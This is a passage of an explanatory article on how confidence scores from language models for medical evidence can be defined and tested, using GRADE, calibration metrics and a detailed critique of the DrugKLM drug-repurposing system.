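# Scoring confidence in evidence with language models, expert rubrics and step-by-step reasoning

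## What a confidence score for a body of evidence can mean

Evidence synthesis means drawing one conclusion from many pieces of evidence. In medicine it usually takes the form of a systematic review, in which reviewers search for every study on a question, appraise each one and combine the results. The reviewers then have to tell readers how far to trust the conclusion. A large language model can attempt that last step too. Given the studies, it returns a confidence score, which is a number or label for how well they support the conclusion.

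For example, Cochrane's *Zinc for the prevention and treatment of the common cold*, a 2024 systematic review, covers 34 randomised trials with 8,526 participants. Eight of those trials, with 972 participants, measured how long colds lasted in people who took zinc as a treatment. On average, zinc shortened colds by 2.37 days (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 4.21). That is a large effect, since colds in the placebo groups lasted about a week, according to Cochrane's *Inconclusive evidence suggests zinc may slightly shorten common cold*. The reviewers still had little confidence in the result because some trials did not properly report how they had assigned people to zinc or placebo, and the trials gave zinc in very different ways.

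Suppose someone gives a language model the eight trial reports and asks how well they support the claim that zinc shortens colds. They can ask for just a number, or they can also supply a rubric, which is a fixed list of criteria with described levels and sometimes weights. The criteria might be how well the trials were run, whether their results match, and how many people took part. They can also ask for a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes out before it gives its score. If the model works through the rubric and returns 80 out of 100, but the request was loosely worded, it is unclear what the 80 refers to.

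### Three readings of a score of 80

| Reading | What 80 means for zinc | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | The model answered "yes, zinc shortens colds", with an 80% chance that this answer is correct | The correct answers to many such questions |
| Strength of the evidence | The trials reach 80 of 100 points on an agreed standard | Expert ratings of the same evidence by the same standard |
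| Chance of an outcome | The next large trial has an 80% chance of finding that zinc shortens colds by at least a day | The results of many such trials |

These readings can give very different numbers for the same trials even when the model makes no mistake. A model might be 95% sure that "low" is the correct label for the zinc evidence, score the strength of that evidence at 30 out of 100, and put the chance of a favourable next trial at 60%. A reader cannot use any of these numbers without knowing what it measures.

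A model's confidence in its answer can be measured in two ways. Verbalized confidence is what the model states in its text. Confidence can also be computed from the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens, the word fragments it writes one at a time. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) multiplies the token probabilities of a label to get a raw confidence, then divides by the total raw confidence of all the possible labels. If the raw values for "high", "moderate", "low" and "very low" are 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the normalised confidence in "high" is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.6. In the paper's tests, normalised confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than raw confidence did, for every model and task.

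Either form refers to the label the model chose, even when that label is "no". *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) gives the conversion for yes/no questions. If the model answers "yes" with confidence c, the probability of "yes" is c, and if it answers "no" with confidence c, the probability of "yes" is 1 − c. A "no" with confidence 0.95 therefore means a 0.05 probability that the claim is true. Pooling raw confidences from a mix of "yes" and "no" answers, without this conversion, treats a confident "no" the same as a confident "yes".

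It is unclear how much of the existing research on model confidence applies to evidence synthesis. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys the literature up to May 2025. The experiments it describes mostly use tasks such as trivia questions, where the one right answer is a word or short phrase. It also cites an extensive study in which the verbalized confidence of models such as GPT-4 was too high. Models have changed a good deal since then, and weighing conflicting trials is a different task from answering trivia questions. The warning about overconfidence is still worth keeping, though the particular numbers probably do not apply to evidence synthesis.

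In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), a benchmark of football forecasts, seven model versions gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and separately rated their overall confidence in each forecast. The outcome probabilities broadly matched how often each result occurred, with deviations in several ranges. Forecasts with higher self-reported confidence were also more often right. The model's favoured result came true in 49.8% of the least confident group of forecasts and 73.1% of the most confident. The paper nonetheless warns that this confidence is not a calibrated probability of being correct, so a confidence of 80 should not be read as an 80% chance.

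### GRADE, the best-known human standard

The strength of evidence only has meaning relative to a standard. The best known standard in medicine is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which an informal group of methodologists started in 2000. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* reports that more than 120 organisations endorse or use it.

GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, "high" means the raters have a lot of confidence that the true effect is similar to the estimate, and "moderate" means the true effect is probably close to it. "Low" means the true effect might be markedly different from the estimate, and "very low" means it probably is.

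Each outcome gets its own rating. In the zinc review, the evidence that treatment shortens colds is low certainty, the evidence that it causes more non-serious side effects is moderate certainty, and the evidence on whether people still have a cold at the end of follow-up is very low certainty. A single score for "the evidence on zinc" would hide these differences.

*Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure that Cochrane reviewers follow. Randomised trials start at high certainty. Non-randomised studies, which compare people who happened to receive a treatment with people who did not, start at low, because the groups may differ in ways nobody measured. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a tool that already accounts for the lack of randomisation, start these studies at high but should then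 generally take off two levels for the lack of randomisation, which brings them back to low.

From the starting level, reviewers consider five reasons for rating down:

- Risk of bias covers flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies. In trials of compression stockings for long flights, the measurement of leg swelling was not blind to who had worn the stockings.
- Inconsistency means that studies disagree and nobody can explain why. The eight zinc trials had an I² of 97%, which means that chance accounts for very little of the variation between their results.
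- Indirectness means that the studies address a somewhat different question: other patients, another version of the treatment, or a stand-in for the outcome that matters. The stocking trials measured swelling on a scale that nobody had validated.
- Imprecision means that the data leave a wide range of possible effects. Stockings seemed to cut the risk of superficial vein thrombosis by more than half (a risk ratio of 0.45), but the confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 1.13 and so included a small increase. The reviewers rated this outcome moderate.
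- Publication bias means that studies with unwelcome results are missing. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, cite 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the 38 that the agency deemed positive, 37 reached print. Of the 36 it deemed negative or questionable, 22 never did, and 11 appeared as if they were positive.

A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. The lowest possible rating is very low. The evidence from the zinc trials on the length of colds started at high because the trials were randomised, and was then lowered by two levels.

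Reviewers can also rate evidence up, mainly for non-randomised studies. The handbook gives three reasons: a large effect, a dose-response gradient (more treatment, more effect), and remaining biases that would have hidden the effect rather than produced it. For large effects, Guyatt and colleagues suggest considering one level up when the relative risk is above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels when it is above 5 or below 0.2. Observational studies of sudden infant death found an odds ratio of 4.46 for babies sleeping on their fronts compared with their backs, which would justify one level up. A dose-response gradient is a riskier reason to rate up. Several studies once found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but the cause was smoking, and heavy smokers drank more coffee.

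*Core GRADE 4* keeps only large effects and dose-response as reasons for rating up. It is part of a 2025 series that restates the method because, according to *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025), twenty years of separate papers had left the guidance out of date and poorly organised. A prompt that includes "use GRADE" should therefore specify which version. The Working Group also discourages "modified GRADE" approaches. Under its minimum requirements, raters must consider every domain and use GRADE's own categories, so a scale from 0 to 100 with GRADE's domains as headings is a different instrument.

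### Certainty relative to a threshold

GRADE formally defines certainty of evidence as certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold, or within a chosen range (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017, *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence*). This differs from the plain-language meanings of the four levels, which suggest that reviewers rate how close an estimate is to the truth. *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, 2025) kept the formal definition and dropped only a confusing set of categories for how much context went into the choice of threshold.

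The 2017 paper gives a hypothetical example in which trials of a drug show an absolute reduction in strokes of 1.3%, with a confidence interval from 0.6% to 2.0%. If the drug is cheap and safe, a reduction of 0.5% would be enough to recommend it. The whole interval is above 0.5%, so with no other concerns the certainty is high. If the drug also causes some heart attacks, doctors may want a reduction of at least 1%. Part of the interval is below 1%, so the certainty drops to moderate even though the trial data are the same.

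With real data, too, the certainty rating can depend on the threshold reviewers choose. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia in which treatment led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Reviewers do not rate down for imprecision if they ask only whether the drugs reduce deaths at all, or if they set the smallest important difference at 5 deaths per 1,000. They do rate down if they set it at 10. The resulting certainty level determines the wording of the conclusion. A treatment "likely" has an important benefit if the evidence is of moderate certainty, and "may" have one if it is of low certainty.

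The question "How certain is the evidence that corticosteroids reduce deaths from pneumonia?" has more than one correct answer until the person asking supplies a threshold. If a language model gives different labels in two runs, it may have used a different threshold each time.

GRADE has two other limits as a standard for judging a model's scores. BMJ Best Practice describes it as subjective and impossible to apply mechanically, and says that two people could reasonably rate the same evidence differently, so a model that departs from one expert's rating is not necessarily wrong. GRADE also attaches no percentage to its levels, such as 70% for "moderate". We would need data, not just the definitions of the levels, to know whether later studies confirm higher-rated results more often.

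### Four properties of a score

People who call a score reliable may have any of four properties in mind:

- Repeatability is how closely scores match when the same evidence goes through the scorer again, under the same or trivially changed conditions, such as the trials in a different order.
- Agreement is how closely the model's scores match those of human experts.
- Discrimination is how well the scores rank true conclusions above false ones, whatever the numbers themselves mean.
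- Calibration is the match between stated confidence and observed frequency. If a scorer is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it scores at 0.7 prove true.

Testing repeatability requires only a second run. Testing agreement requires experts to rate the same evidence, and this is the natural test for a score meant to measure the strength of evidence by a standard such as GRADE. Testing discrimination and calibration requires outcomes, meaning later or independent facts that show whether the conclusion was right, such as a new trial result. When the score measures confidence in an answer, the correct answers serve as the outcomes.

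Researchers often report agreement as a Spearman correlation. They rank the claims by the model's score, rank them again by the experts' score, and measure how well the two orders match. The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed orders and around 0 when the orders have nothing to do with each other. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (N(N² − 1))

where N is the number of claims and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of claim i. If a model and an expert panel rank five claims identically except for swapping the top two, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Only the order matters. A model that gives 90, 80 and 70 where the experts give 50, 40 and 30 has a perfect Spearman correlation and is 40 points too high every time.

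The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. The same scorer can do well on one criterion and fail on another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) includes tests of Jev Choice, a commercial model that gives verdicts on rubric criteria. On a criterion for correctness, its confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76. On a criterion for how engaging a text is, the AUROC was 0.52, and 83.1% of the verdicts were wrong at a mean confidence of 0.72. The vendor computes that confidence from the spread of the model's probabilities, using a formula it does not fully disclose, so perhaps 0.72 was never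 meant as a chance of being right, although many users would read it that way.

### Brier score and calibration error on ten claims

Suppose a scorer has rated ten claims, each of the form "this drug will succeed in its next trial", and the trials have since finished. Five of the claims proved true.

| Score | Claims | Proved true | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
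| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome oᵢ, which is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it did not:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A true claim at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a false one adds 0.81. The four claims at 0.9 add 0.84, the four at 0.6 add 1.04 and the two at 0.2 add 0.08. Dividing the sum of 1.96 by ten gives a Brier score of 0.196, where lower is better and zero is perfect.

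Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts claims with similar scores into groups and averages the gap between stated confidence and observed frequency, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |fₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of claims in group k, fₖ is the share of them that proved true, and cₖ is the group's mean score. For the ten claims, this is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.14. The scorer was too confident in all three groups.

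Ten claims are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge a scorer. In the group of four claims, the share that proves true can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated scorer would show a gap at 90% confidence. ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the lines between groups, while the Brier score doesn't use groups.

### The scorer that always answers 90

A scorer that returns 90 for every claim, whatever the evidence, is perfectly repeatable. If experts rate nine out of ten bodies of evidence as "high" and 90 counts as "high", it also agrees with them nine times out of ten. But a reader learns nothing about a claim from its score, because every claim gets the same one. The Spearman correlation is undefined for this scorer because it doesn't rank the claims.

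The table compares it with three others on the same ten claims.

| Scorer | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original scores | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.196 |
| The original scores, halved | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.229 |
| Always 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.410 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.250 |

Halving every score leaves the ranking intact, so the AUROC stays at 0.78 while calibration gets worse. This doesn't matter to a user who only wants to know which drugs to look at first, but one who multiplies the score by the value of a success would badly misestimate the expected payoff. The scorer that always gives 0.5 has a perfect ECE because half of the claims proved true, but like the one that always gives 0.9, it can't tell good drugs from bad. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so the original scores do better on it than the constant 0.5, at 0.196 against 0.250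 (lower is better).

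## A complete example: scoring drugs for new uses with DrugKLM

Drug repurposing is the search for new uses for existing drugs. The evidence for any one use tends to be scattered across laboratory databases, trial registers and papers that may mention the drug only in passing. DrugKLM, a system from the US National Library of Medicine and its collaborators, gathers this evidence for one drug and one disease and has a language model score it from 0 to 100. Wei, Day and colleagues (2026) describe each stage in *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* and compare the scores with patient survival data, trial records and expert judgements.

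### Finding candidate drugs

The user types a description of a disease, such as "BRAF V600E-mutated cutaneous melanoma". A language model picks out the name of the disease and any gene variant. DrugKLM then looks up the disease in PrimeKG, a knowledge graph (a network of drugs, genes, diseases and other entities joined by relations such as "indication"). PrimeKG has no entry for cutaneous melanoma, so the system uses the nearest one, melanoma. It keeps the user's full description for the later prompts.

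Two searches then produce a list of candidate drugs. In one, models trained on the graph rank drugs by how plausible an "indication" link between each drug and the disease is. In the other, a language model breaks the disease down into mechanisms, such as an overactive signalling pathway, and names up to 50 drugs that act on each mechanism.

Wei and colleagues checked the searches against PharmacotherapyDB, a catalogue in which physicians have listed 1,145 treatments for 91 diseases. A single prompt to GPT-4.0 found 14.15% of these treatments, the two-stage prompt found 60.26%, and the full system found 81.05%. Some of the gain from the two-stage prompt may come from longer lists, since asking for up to 50 drugs per mechanism gives more chances of a hit. The graph models may also have had an advantage, because PrimeKG already contains known indications and the paper describes no step that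 removes the test treatments from it. These percentages measure only the search, since a treatment counts as found whatever confidence score it later receives.

### The evidence for each pair

For each pair of a drug and a disease, DrugKLM assembles drug, gene and pathway evidence.

The drug evidence consists of up to five PubMed snippets that mention both the drug and the disease, sections of the drug's label from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and up to ten short paths through the knowledge graph. A path might run from the drug to a protein it blocks, then to the disease. Each link in a path has a plausibility between 0 and 1, and the path's score is the geometric mean of these values, so one weak link lowers the score of the whole path. For example, a path with links of 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6.

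For the gene evidence, the system collects papers, database entries and graph paths that connect individual genes to the drug and to the disease. A language model picks up to ten genes that seem most relevant and writes a short summary of each. The model that scores the pair relies partly on these summaries, so any mistake in them can carry over into the score.

The pathway evidence comes from experiments on cells. LINCS, a US National Institutes of Health programme, recorded how human cells respond to drugs and to changes in their genes, according to *L2S2* (2025), a paper about a search engine for these data. A drug's signature is the record of which genes it makes more or less active. The review *Advances in Computational Drug Repurposing, Driver Genes, and Therapeutics in Lung Adenocarcinoma* (2025) reports that the LINCS method, L1000, measures only 978 genes directly and infers the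 rest, and that its results depend on cell type.

DrugKLM combines the LINCS experiments on a drug into one signature, giving more weight to lower doses and to more potent drugs. The dose weight is

w = e^(−0.5 ln(1 + dose)) = 1 / √(1 + dose)

with the dose in micromoles per litre. An experiment at a dose of 3 gets a weight of 0.5, and one at a dose of 8 gets 0.33. If a gene became more active in two experiments at a dose of 3 and less active in one at a dose of 8, its dose score is (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.33) / 3, or 0.22. The system computes a potency score in the same way, rescales both, and adds them with weights of 0.2 for dose and 0.8 for potency. It keeps the 200 genes with the strongest increases and the 200 with the strongest decreases, and a standard tool, Enrichr, reports which biological pathways they belong to.

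### Support, risks and score

The scoring language model receives all this evidence and works through it in a fixed order. It first summarises the evidence in favour of the drug, then sets out risks and limitations, such as toxicity, effects on unintended targets and conflicting findings. Finally, it gives a confidence score, which Wei and colleagues describe as the overall strength of the repurposing hypothesis.

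As described, the score measures the strength of evidence. It is based on a scoring guideline that Wei and colleagues developed with domain experts and wrote into the prompt. Neither the article nor its supplement includes the guideline, although the supplement prints two other prompts in full. From the publication alone, a reader can't tell how many points a small trial is worth, how much a serious side effect lowers the score, or what separates a 60 from an 80. Anyone who wants to reuse the guideline would have to look for it in the code, which is on GitHub, according to the paper.

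### A rule that adds up points

One of the two printed prompts is a simpler scorer that Wei and colleagues built for comparison. It receives the same evidence and has a language model award points by a fixed rule:

| Evidence | Stronger case | Weaker case |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and disease | 40 points for direct evidence supported by trial reports or FDA-approved indications | 20 points for indirect or preclinical evidence, such as cell or animal studies |
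| Genes | 30 points for multiple disease-relevant genes with known mechanistic links | 15 points for limited or indirect associations |
| Pathways | 20 points for statistically significant, disease-relevant pathways | 10 points for nominally significant or generic pathways |
| FDA approval | 10 points for approval for any use | None |

Atovaquone, an approved drug for parasitic infections, is DrugKLM's main suggestion for melanoma. Its positive preclinical results in melanoma are worth 20 points, and its approval is worth 10. Suppose the model gives 30 points for good links to several melanoma genes and 10 for pathways it rates as generic. The total is then 20 + 10 + 30 + 10 = 70.

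Even this rule leaves room for judgement. The pathway analysis linked atovaquone to immune and metabolic processes involved in how melanoma responds to immunotherapy. A model could reasonably classify these pathways as disease-relevant, which would raise the total from 70 to 80. It could instead classify the gene links as indirect, which would lower the total from 70 to 55. Wei and colleagues don't report the score the rule gave atovaquone.

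The rule caps the score at 100, but the points can't add up to more than that anyway. Only 19 different totals are possible, so many drugs will tie. If a user restricts the list to FDA-approved drugs, as DrugKLM does when selecting repurposing candidates, every drug gets the same 10 points for approval. The rule also never subtracts points. A drug that failed in a large trial for the disease still has "clinical trial reports", so a model that follows the wording literally could give it the full 40 points.

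### What the comparison with the rule can show

Wei and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They removed the drug, gene and pathway evidence one at a time, and in a separate test replaced the step-by-step scoring with the points rule. Every change weakened the relationship between the scores and a survival measure based on tumour data, and switching to the rule weakened it more than removing any one type of evidence. They conclude that the gap comes from reasoning and not from differences in the scoring criteria.

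The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the rule changed several things besides the reasoning. It fixed the weights at 40, 30, 20 and 10. It told the model not to reconcile conflicting evidence or make any mechanistic or clinical judgement. It also dropped the analysis of risks, so the model still has to give a risk score but has no instructions for working one out.

The step-by-step scorer can mark down the drug that failed in a large trial, while the rule makes the model add up the points and ignore the conflict in the evidence. If step-by-step scoring gives the better score, the reason may be that it lets the model take the failure into account. A model that was free to weigh the evidence but returned only a number might do just as well.

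Separating the two explanations takes four scorers, all with the same evidence. DrugKLM's ablation has two of them:

| | Model returns only a score | Model writes out its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed points | The comparison rule | Missing |
| Model weighs the evidence under the expert guideline | Missing | DrugKLM |

The bottom row would show what written reasoning adds under the same guideline, and the left column would show what freedom to weigh the evidence adds without written reasoning.

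Chance could also explain the drop in correlation. The original correlation with the survival measure was only −0.149, so even losing most of it would be a small change. The published statistics imply roughly 290 pairs. With that many, if the rule brought the correlation to −0.05 and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.6 with each other, the drop would be about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The paper reports no significance test for the drop. It also doesn't report running either scorer twice on the same evidence, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs.

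### The survival test

The survival measure uses The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour data with patient records. Wei and colleagues scored 150 drugs for each of 12 cancers. For each drug, they tested whether patients lived longer when their tumours already resembled cells exposed to it. The patients need not have taken the drug, so the test does not directly measure whether it helped them.

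For each drug, the researchers measured how closely the gene activity in each tumour matched the drug's LINCS signature. They then estimated a hazard ratio for death, comparing the third of patients with the closest match to the third with the weakest. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means that at any given time the death rate in the close-match group was 80% of the rate in the weak-match group. If DrugKLM's scores track this measure, higher scores should go with lower hazard ratios, giving a negative correlation.

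It was negative, though weak. Wei and colleagues ran the same test on TxGNN, a model that ranks drugs using a medical knowledge graph. Huang, Chandak and colleagues (*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, 2024) designed TxGNN to work even for diseases with few or no treatments, so its advantage should not be greatest for common cancers.

The paper gives the correlations and p-values but not the number of pairs behind them. The number can be worked out from the usual test of a correlation,

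t = ρ √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

where ρ is the Spearman correlation and n the number of pairs. A p-value of 0.0107 corresponds to a t of about 2.57 in absolute value, and with ρ = −0.149 this gives an n of about 290. The same steps give about 55 for TxGNN.

| | DrugKLM | TxGNN |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with the hazard ratio | −0.149 | 0.037 |
| p-value | 0.0107 | 0.7863 |
| Implied number of pairs | About 290 | About 55 |
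| Approximate 95% confidence interval | −0.26 to −0.03 | −0.23 to 0.30 |

DrugKLM's correlation is statistically significant and TxGNN's isn't, but this doesn't mean that the two differ. TxGNN's interval is so wide that it includes DrugKLM's value. To compare two correlations directly, one converts each with Fisher's transformation, which makes the sampling error roughly normal, and divides the difference by its standard error:

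z = (0.150 + 0.037) / √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)) ≈ 0.187 / 0.15 ≈ 1.25

A z of 1.25 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.21, so a gap this large would not be unusual even if the two systems tracked survival equally well. A better comparison would score both systems on the same pairs.

This calculation treats the pairs as independent, but they aren't. All the hazard ratios for one cancer come from the same patients, and drugs that work in similar ways have similar signatures. The 290 pairs therefore carry less information than 290 independent observations would. If they carried only as much as 145 independent observations, a correlation of −0.149 would have a p-value of about 0.07.

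The size of the correlation matters more to a user than its p-value. With a Spearman correlation of −0.149 and roughly normal data, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen drug–disease pairs has the lower hazard ratio about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Pooling the cancers adds another uncertainty. A user usually wants to know which drug to try first for one disease, so the ranking within a cancer matters most. But a pooled correlation can arise just because some cancers have both higher scores and lower hazard ratios on average. Wei and colleagues note that the size and even the direction of the correlation varied from cancer to cancer. With an average of about 24 pairs per cancer, that variation could easily be chance, but the test still can't show whether the ranking works for any particular cancer.

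### The same signatures on both sides

The survival test is not independent of the score, because both use the LINCS signatures. DrugKLM turns a drug's signature into pathway evidence for the scoring model, and the test uses the same signature to sort the patients.

This could produce a correlation even if the drug has no effect on patients. For example, a drug might make cells in a dish divide more slowly, so its signature shows less activity in genes for cell division. Based on this pathway evidence, the scoring model gives the drug a high score as a cancer treatment. Patients whose tumours already have low activity in those genes tend to live longer, because their tumours grow more slowly. The drug then has a high score and a low hazard ratio, whether or not taking it helps.

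The ablation results fit this explanation. Removing the pathway evidence weakened the correlation with survival more than removing either of the other two types of evidence, but only modestly affected how well the scores matched clinical trial records. Wei and colleagues argue instead that pathway signals should matter more for survival because they are closer to what a drug does in the body. Both explanations predict the same result. Even without the pathway evidence, the score isn't fully independent of the test, because the gene evidence also includes LINCS data on how each drug changes the activity of individual genes.

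Research on gene signatures gives more reason for caution. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, found that signatures of laughter after a meal and of social defeat in mice both predicted survival in breast cancer. More than 90% of signatures made of over 100 randomly chosen genes were also significantly associated with survival. Of 47 published breast cancer signatures they tested, 28 did no better than random signatures of the same size.

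Much of this came from cell division, and most of the associations nearly disappeared when Venet and colleagues adjusted the data for it. Shimoni (2018), in *Association between expression of random gene sets and survival*, repeated the analysis on all the cancer types in TCGA, which DrugKLM's test also uses. In most cancer types, random gene sets again predicted survival more often than expected, but this time adjusting for cell division did not remove the effect.

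DrugKLM's signatures have up to 400 genes, a size at which random signatures often predict survival too. Its correlation could still be meaningful, because scores made without information about the signatures would not be expected to track hazard ratios from random sets of genes. But the scorer does have information about what is in the signatures, and this could explain the correlation. The paper doesn't describe a control with random signatures of the same size, the kind Venet and colleagues recommend, which would help to show how much of the hazard ratio is specific to the drug. It also doesn't describe scoring the drugs with all LINCS data removed, which would show whether the rest of the evidence has any relation to survival.

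The signatures are also noisy. Lim and Pavlidis (2021), in *Evaluation of connectivity map shows limited reproducibility in drug repositioning*, studied the Connectivity Map, the resource that inspired LINCS. When they searched its second version using drug signatures from the first, the same drug came out near the top 17% of the time. Such noise would normally hide part of a real relationship, so the true link between DrugKLM's scores and survival could be stronger than −0.149 suggests. But the same noisy signature is used to calculate both the score and the hazard ratio, and shared errors can either hide or create a correlation.

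The lung cancer review cites large evaluations in which drugs that more strongly reversed a disease's gene signature also had greater effects against tumours. This is a reason to include drug signatures in the evidence, but a survival analysis of people who may never have taken the drug still can't replace a trial.

### Agreement with an AI reviewer

Wei and colleagues also compared the scores with records from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial register. A language model read the trials of each drug for each disease and scored the drug's promise from 0 to 100. A cancer biologist had reviewed the prompt, but no one checked the individual scores. These trial-based scores had a correlation of 0.512 with DrugKLM's scores and 0.276 with TxGNN's.

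Both p-values are too small for chance to plausibly explain either correlation. They imply about 3,270 pairs for DrugKLM and 1,550 for TxGNN. It is less clear what the AI reviewer's score measures.

Its prompt gives the most weight to how well the drug's mechanism fits the disease and to early clinical signals. It also lets the reviewer use established knowledge of cancer drugs from outside the trial record. DrugKLM's scorer considers mechanisms too, and it reads papers and drug labels that may describe the same trials. Two language models trained on much the same literature could agree about a mechanism and both be wrong.

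The status of the trial's results is also a major factor in the prompt. Good results get 80 to 100 on this criterion, and bad results get 0 to 19. A trial that finished more than a year ago and never posted results gets 20 to 34. One that is still running within the expected time (less than two years for early-phase trials) gets 50 to 79, although nobody knows yet whether the drug works. A drug can therefore score well on this criterion because researchers have recently become interested in it.

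Known treatments may also account for part of the agreement. Vemurafenib, for example, is an established drug for melanoma with the BRAF V600E mutation. Its FDA label lists that use, and DrugKLM includes the label in the evidence, so the model only has to read the label to give a high score. A test of repurposing would need drugs whose value for the disease was still unknown when the model scored them.

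Wei and colleagues treat this comparison as secondary because it relies on an AI reviewer, and that seems right. The correlation is over three times as strong as the one with survival, but the AI reviewer has far more in common with the scorer than the survival data do.

### What the experts judged

For the human comparison, clinicians and cancer researchers reviewed each system's 30 top-ranked drugs for each of five cancers: liver, colon and pancreatic cancer, melanoma, and glioblastoma (a brain cancer). The review was blinded, which guards against favouring one system's choices. They used shared guidelines to record the highest level of clinical evidence each drug had reached for the disease, alone or in combination with other drugs.

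DrugKLM's lists had more drugs with positive mechanistic or clinical evidence than TxGNN's. They also had more immunotherapies and drugs aimed at particular molecular targets, while TxGNN's had more traditional chemotherapy drugs, such as lomustine and carmustine. DrugKLM often found the same chemotherapy drugs but ranked them lower.

This helps someone choose between the two systems, but it doesn't test whether DrugKLM's scores agree with expert scores. The experts placed drugs in categories, such as a stage of clinical testing, rather than reading DrugKLM's evidence and rating it by the same guideline. A drug could have reached a late-stage trial and still have weak support, or have strong laboratory support and no trial.

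The experts also saw only the top of each list. Without a sample of drugs that DrugKLM scored at 20 or 40, we can't tell whether the evidence gets weaker as the score falls. According to the paper, each disease had at least one curator, so some may have had only one. The paper also doesn't report how often two experts chose the same category.

DrugKLM uses information about trials and approvals, so its top drugs can be expected to have more of both. A list full of treatments that have already done well in trials helps a doctor who wants a well-supported option, but it is less helpful to a researcher who wants an overlooked drug. TxGNN's lists contained more drugs with little research behind them in the disease, which Wei and colleagues attribute to TxGNN's focus on rare and neglected diseases.

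### A ranking used as a measurement

Wei and colleagues call the confidence score an "ordinal prioritization signal", so a drug that scores 80 should rank above one that scores 60, but the 20-point gap has no fixed meaning. They add that scores from the rubric tend to cluster at certain values.

The paper's tests fit this modest reading, since the correlations use only the order of the scores and the expert comparison uses only the top of the list. The methods section describes a scale from 0 to 1, like a probability, but the paper reports no test of calibration, so there is no basis for reading 0.8 as an 80% chance of success.

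The paper's case study, however, uses the scores for more than ranking. To find a drug for melanoma, Wei and colleagues scored drugs separately for four subtypes (cutaneous, acral, mucosal and uveal). They then applied principal component analysis, which condenses several numbers per drug into fewer, and sorted the drugs into five clusters. This analysis depends on the distances between scores, so if a second run moved a drug's score for acral melanoma from 70 to 80, the drug could end up in another cluster. Without repeated runs, it is hard to know how many of the differences between subtypes are real.

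Atovaquone was in the cluster with high scores for all four subtypes. It ranked first among drugs approved for another disease that also had positive preclinical results in melanoma. Wei and colleagues then looked in existing patient data for signs that it might help. Atovaquone blocks mitochondrial complex III, part of the cell's energy supply, so they used low activity of three complex III genes as a stand-in for treatment. In TCGA, melanoma patients with low activity of these genes had a hazard ratio for death of 0.56.

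Wei and colleagues also suggest that atovaquone might strengthen nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Among patients who received nivolumab, low activity of the three genes was associated with longer survival, with a hazard ratio of 0.47 (p = 0.0746) in samples taken before treatment and 0.41 (p = 0.0475) in samples taken during it. They describe the second association as stronger, but although only its p-value is below 0.05, the hazard ratios are too close and too uncertain to show a real difference. None of these analyses involved giving anyone atovaquone for melanoma. They say that high-scoring predictions still need experiments in cells or animals.

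## Writing the rubric: criteria, levels and labels

A rubric for scoring evidence has to explain what separates a 60 from an 80, which the DrugKLM paper does not do. It also has to specify what each criterion covers, what the model should do when information is missing, and whether the model must quote a source for each rating. Most research on these choices comes from grading essays, summaries and chatbot answers, so it applies to evidence synthesis only by analogy. CalBrief, a small benchmark discussed below, is closer because its task is to judge how strongly a set of papers supports a conclusion.

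### Which criteria

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) has a language model write scoring criteria. It tells the model that each criterion should cover one requirement, state what counts as passing, include the fact or result needed to check it, and let valid alternatives pass. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, adds that the score on one criterion should not depend on the others.

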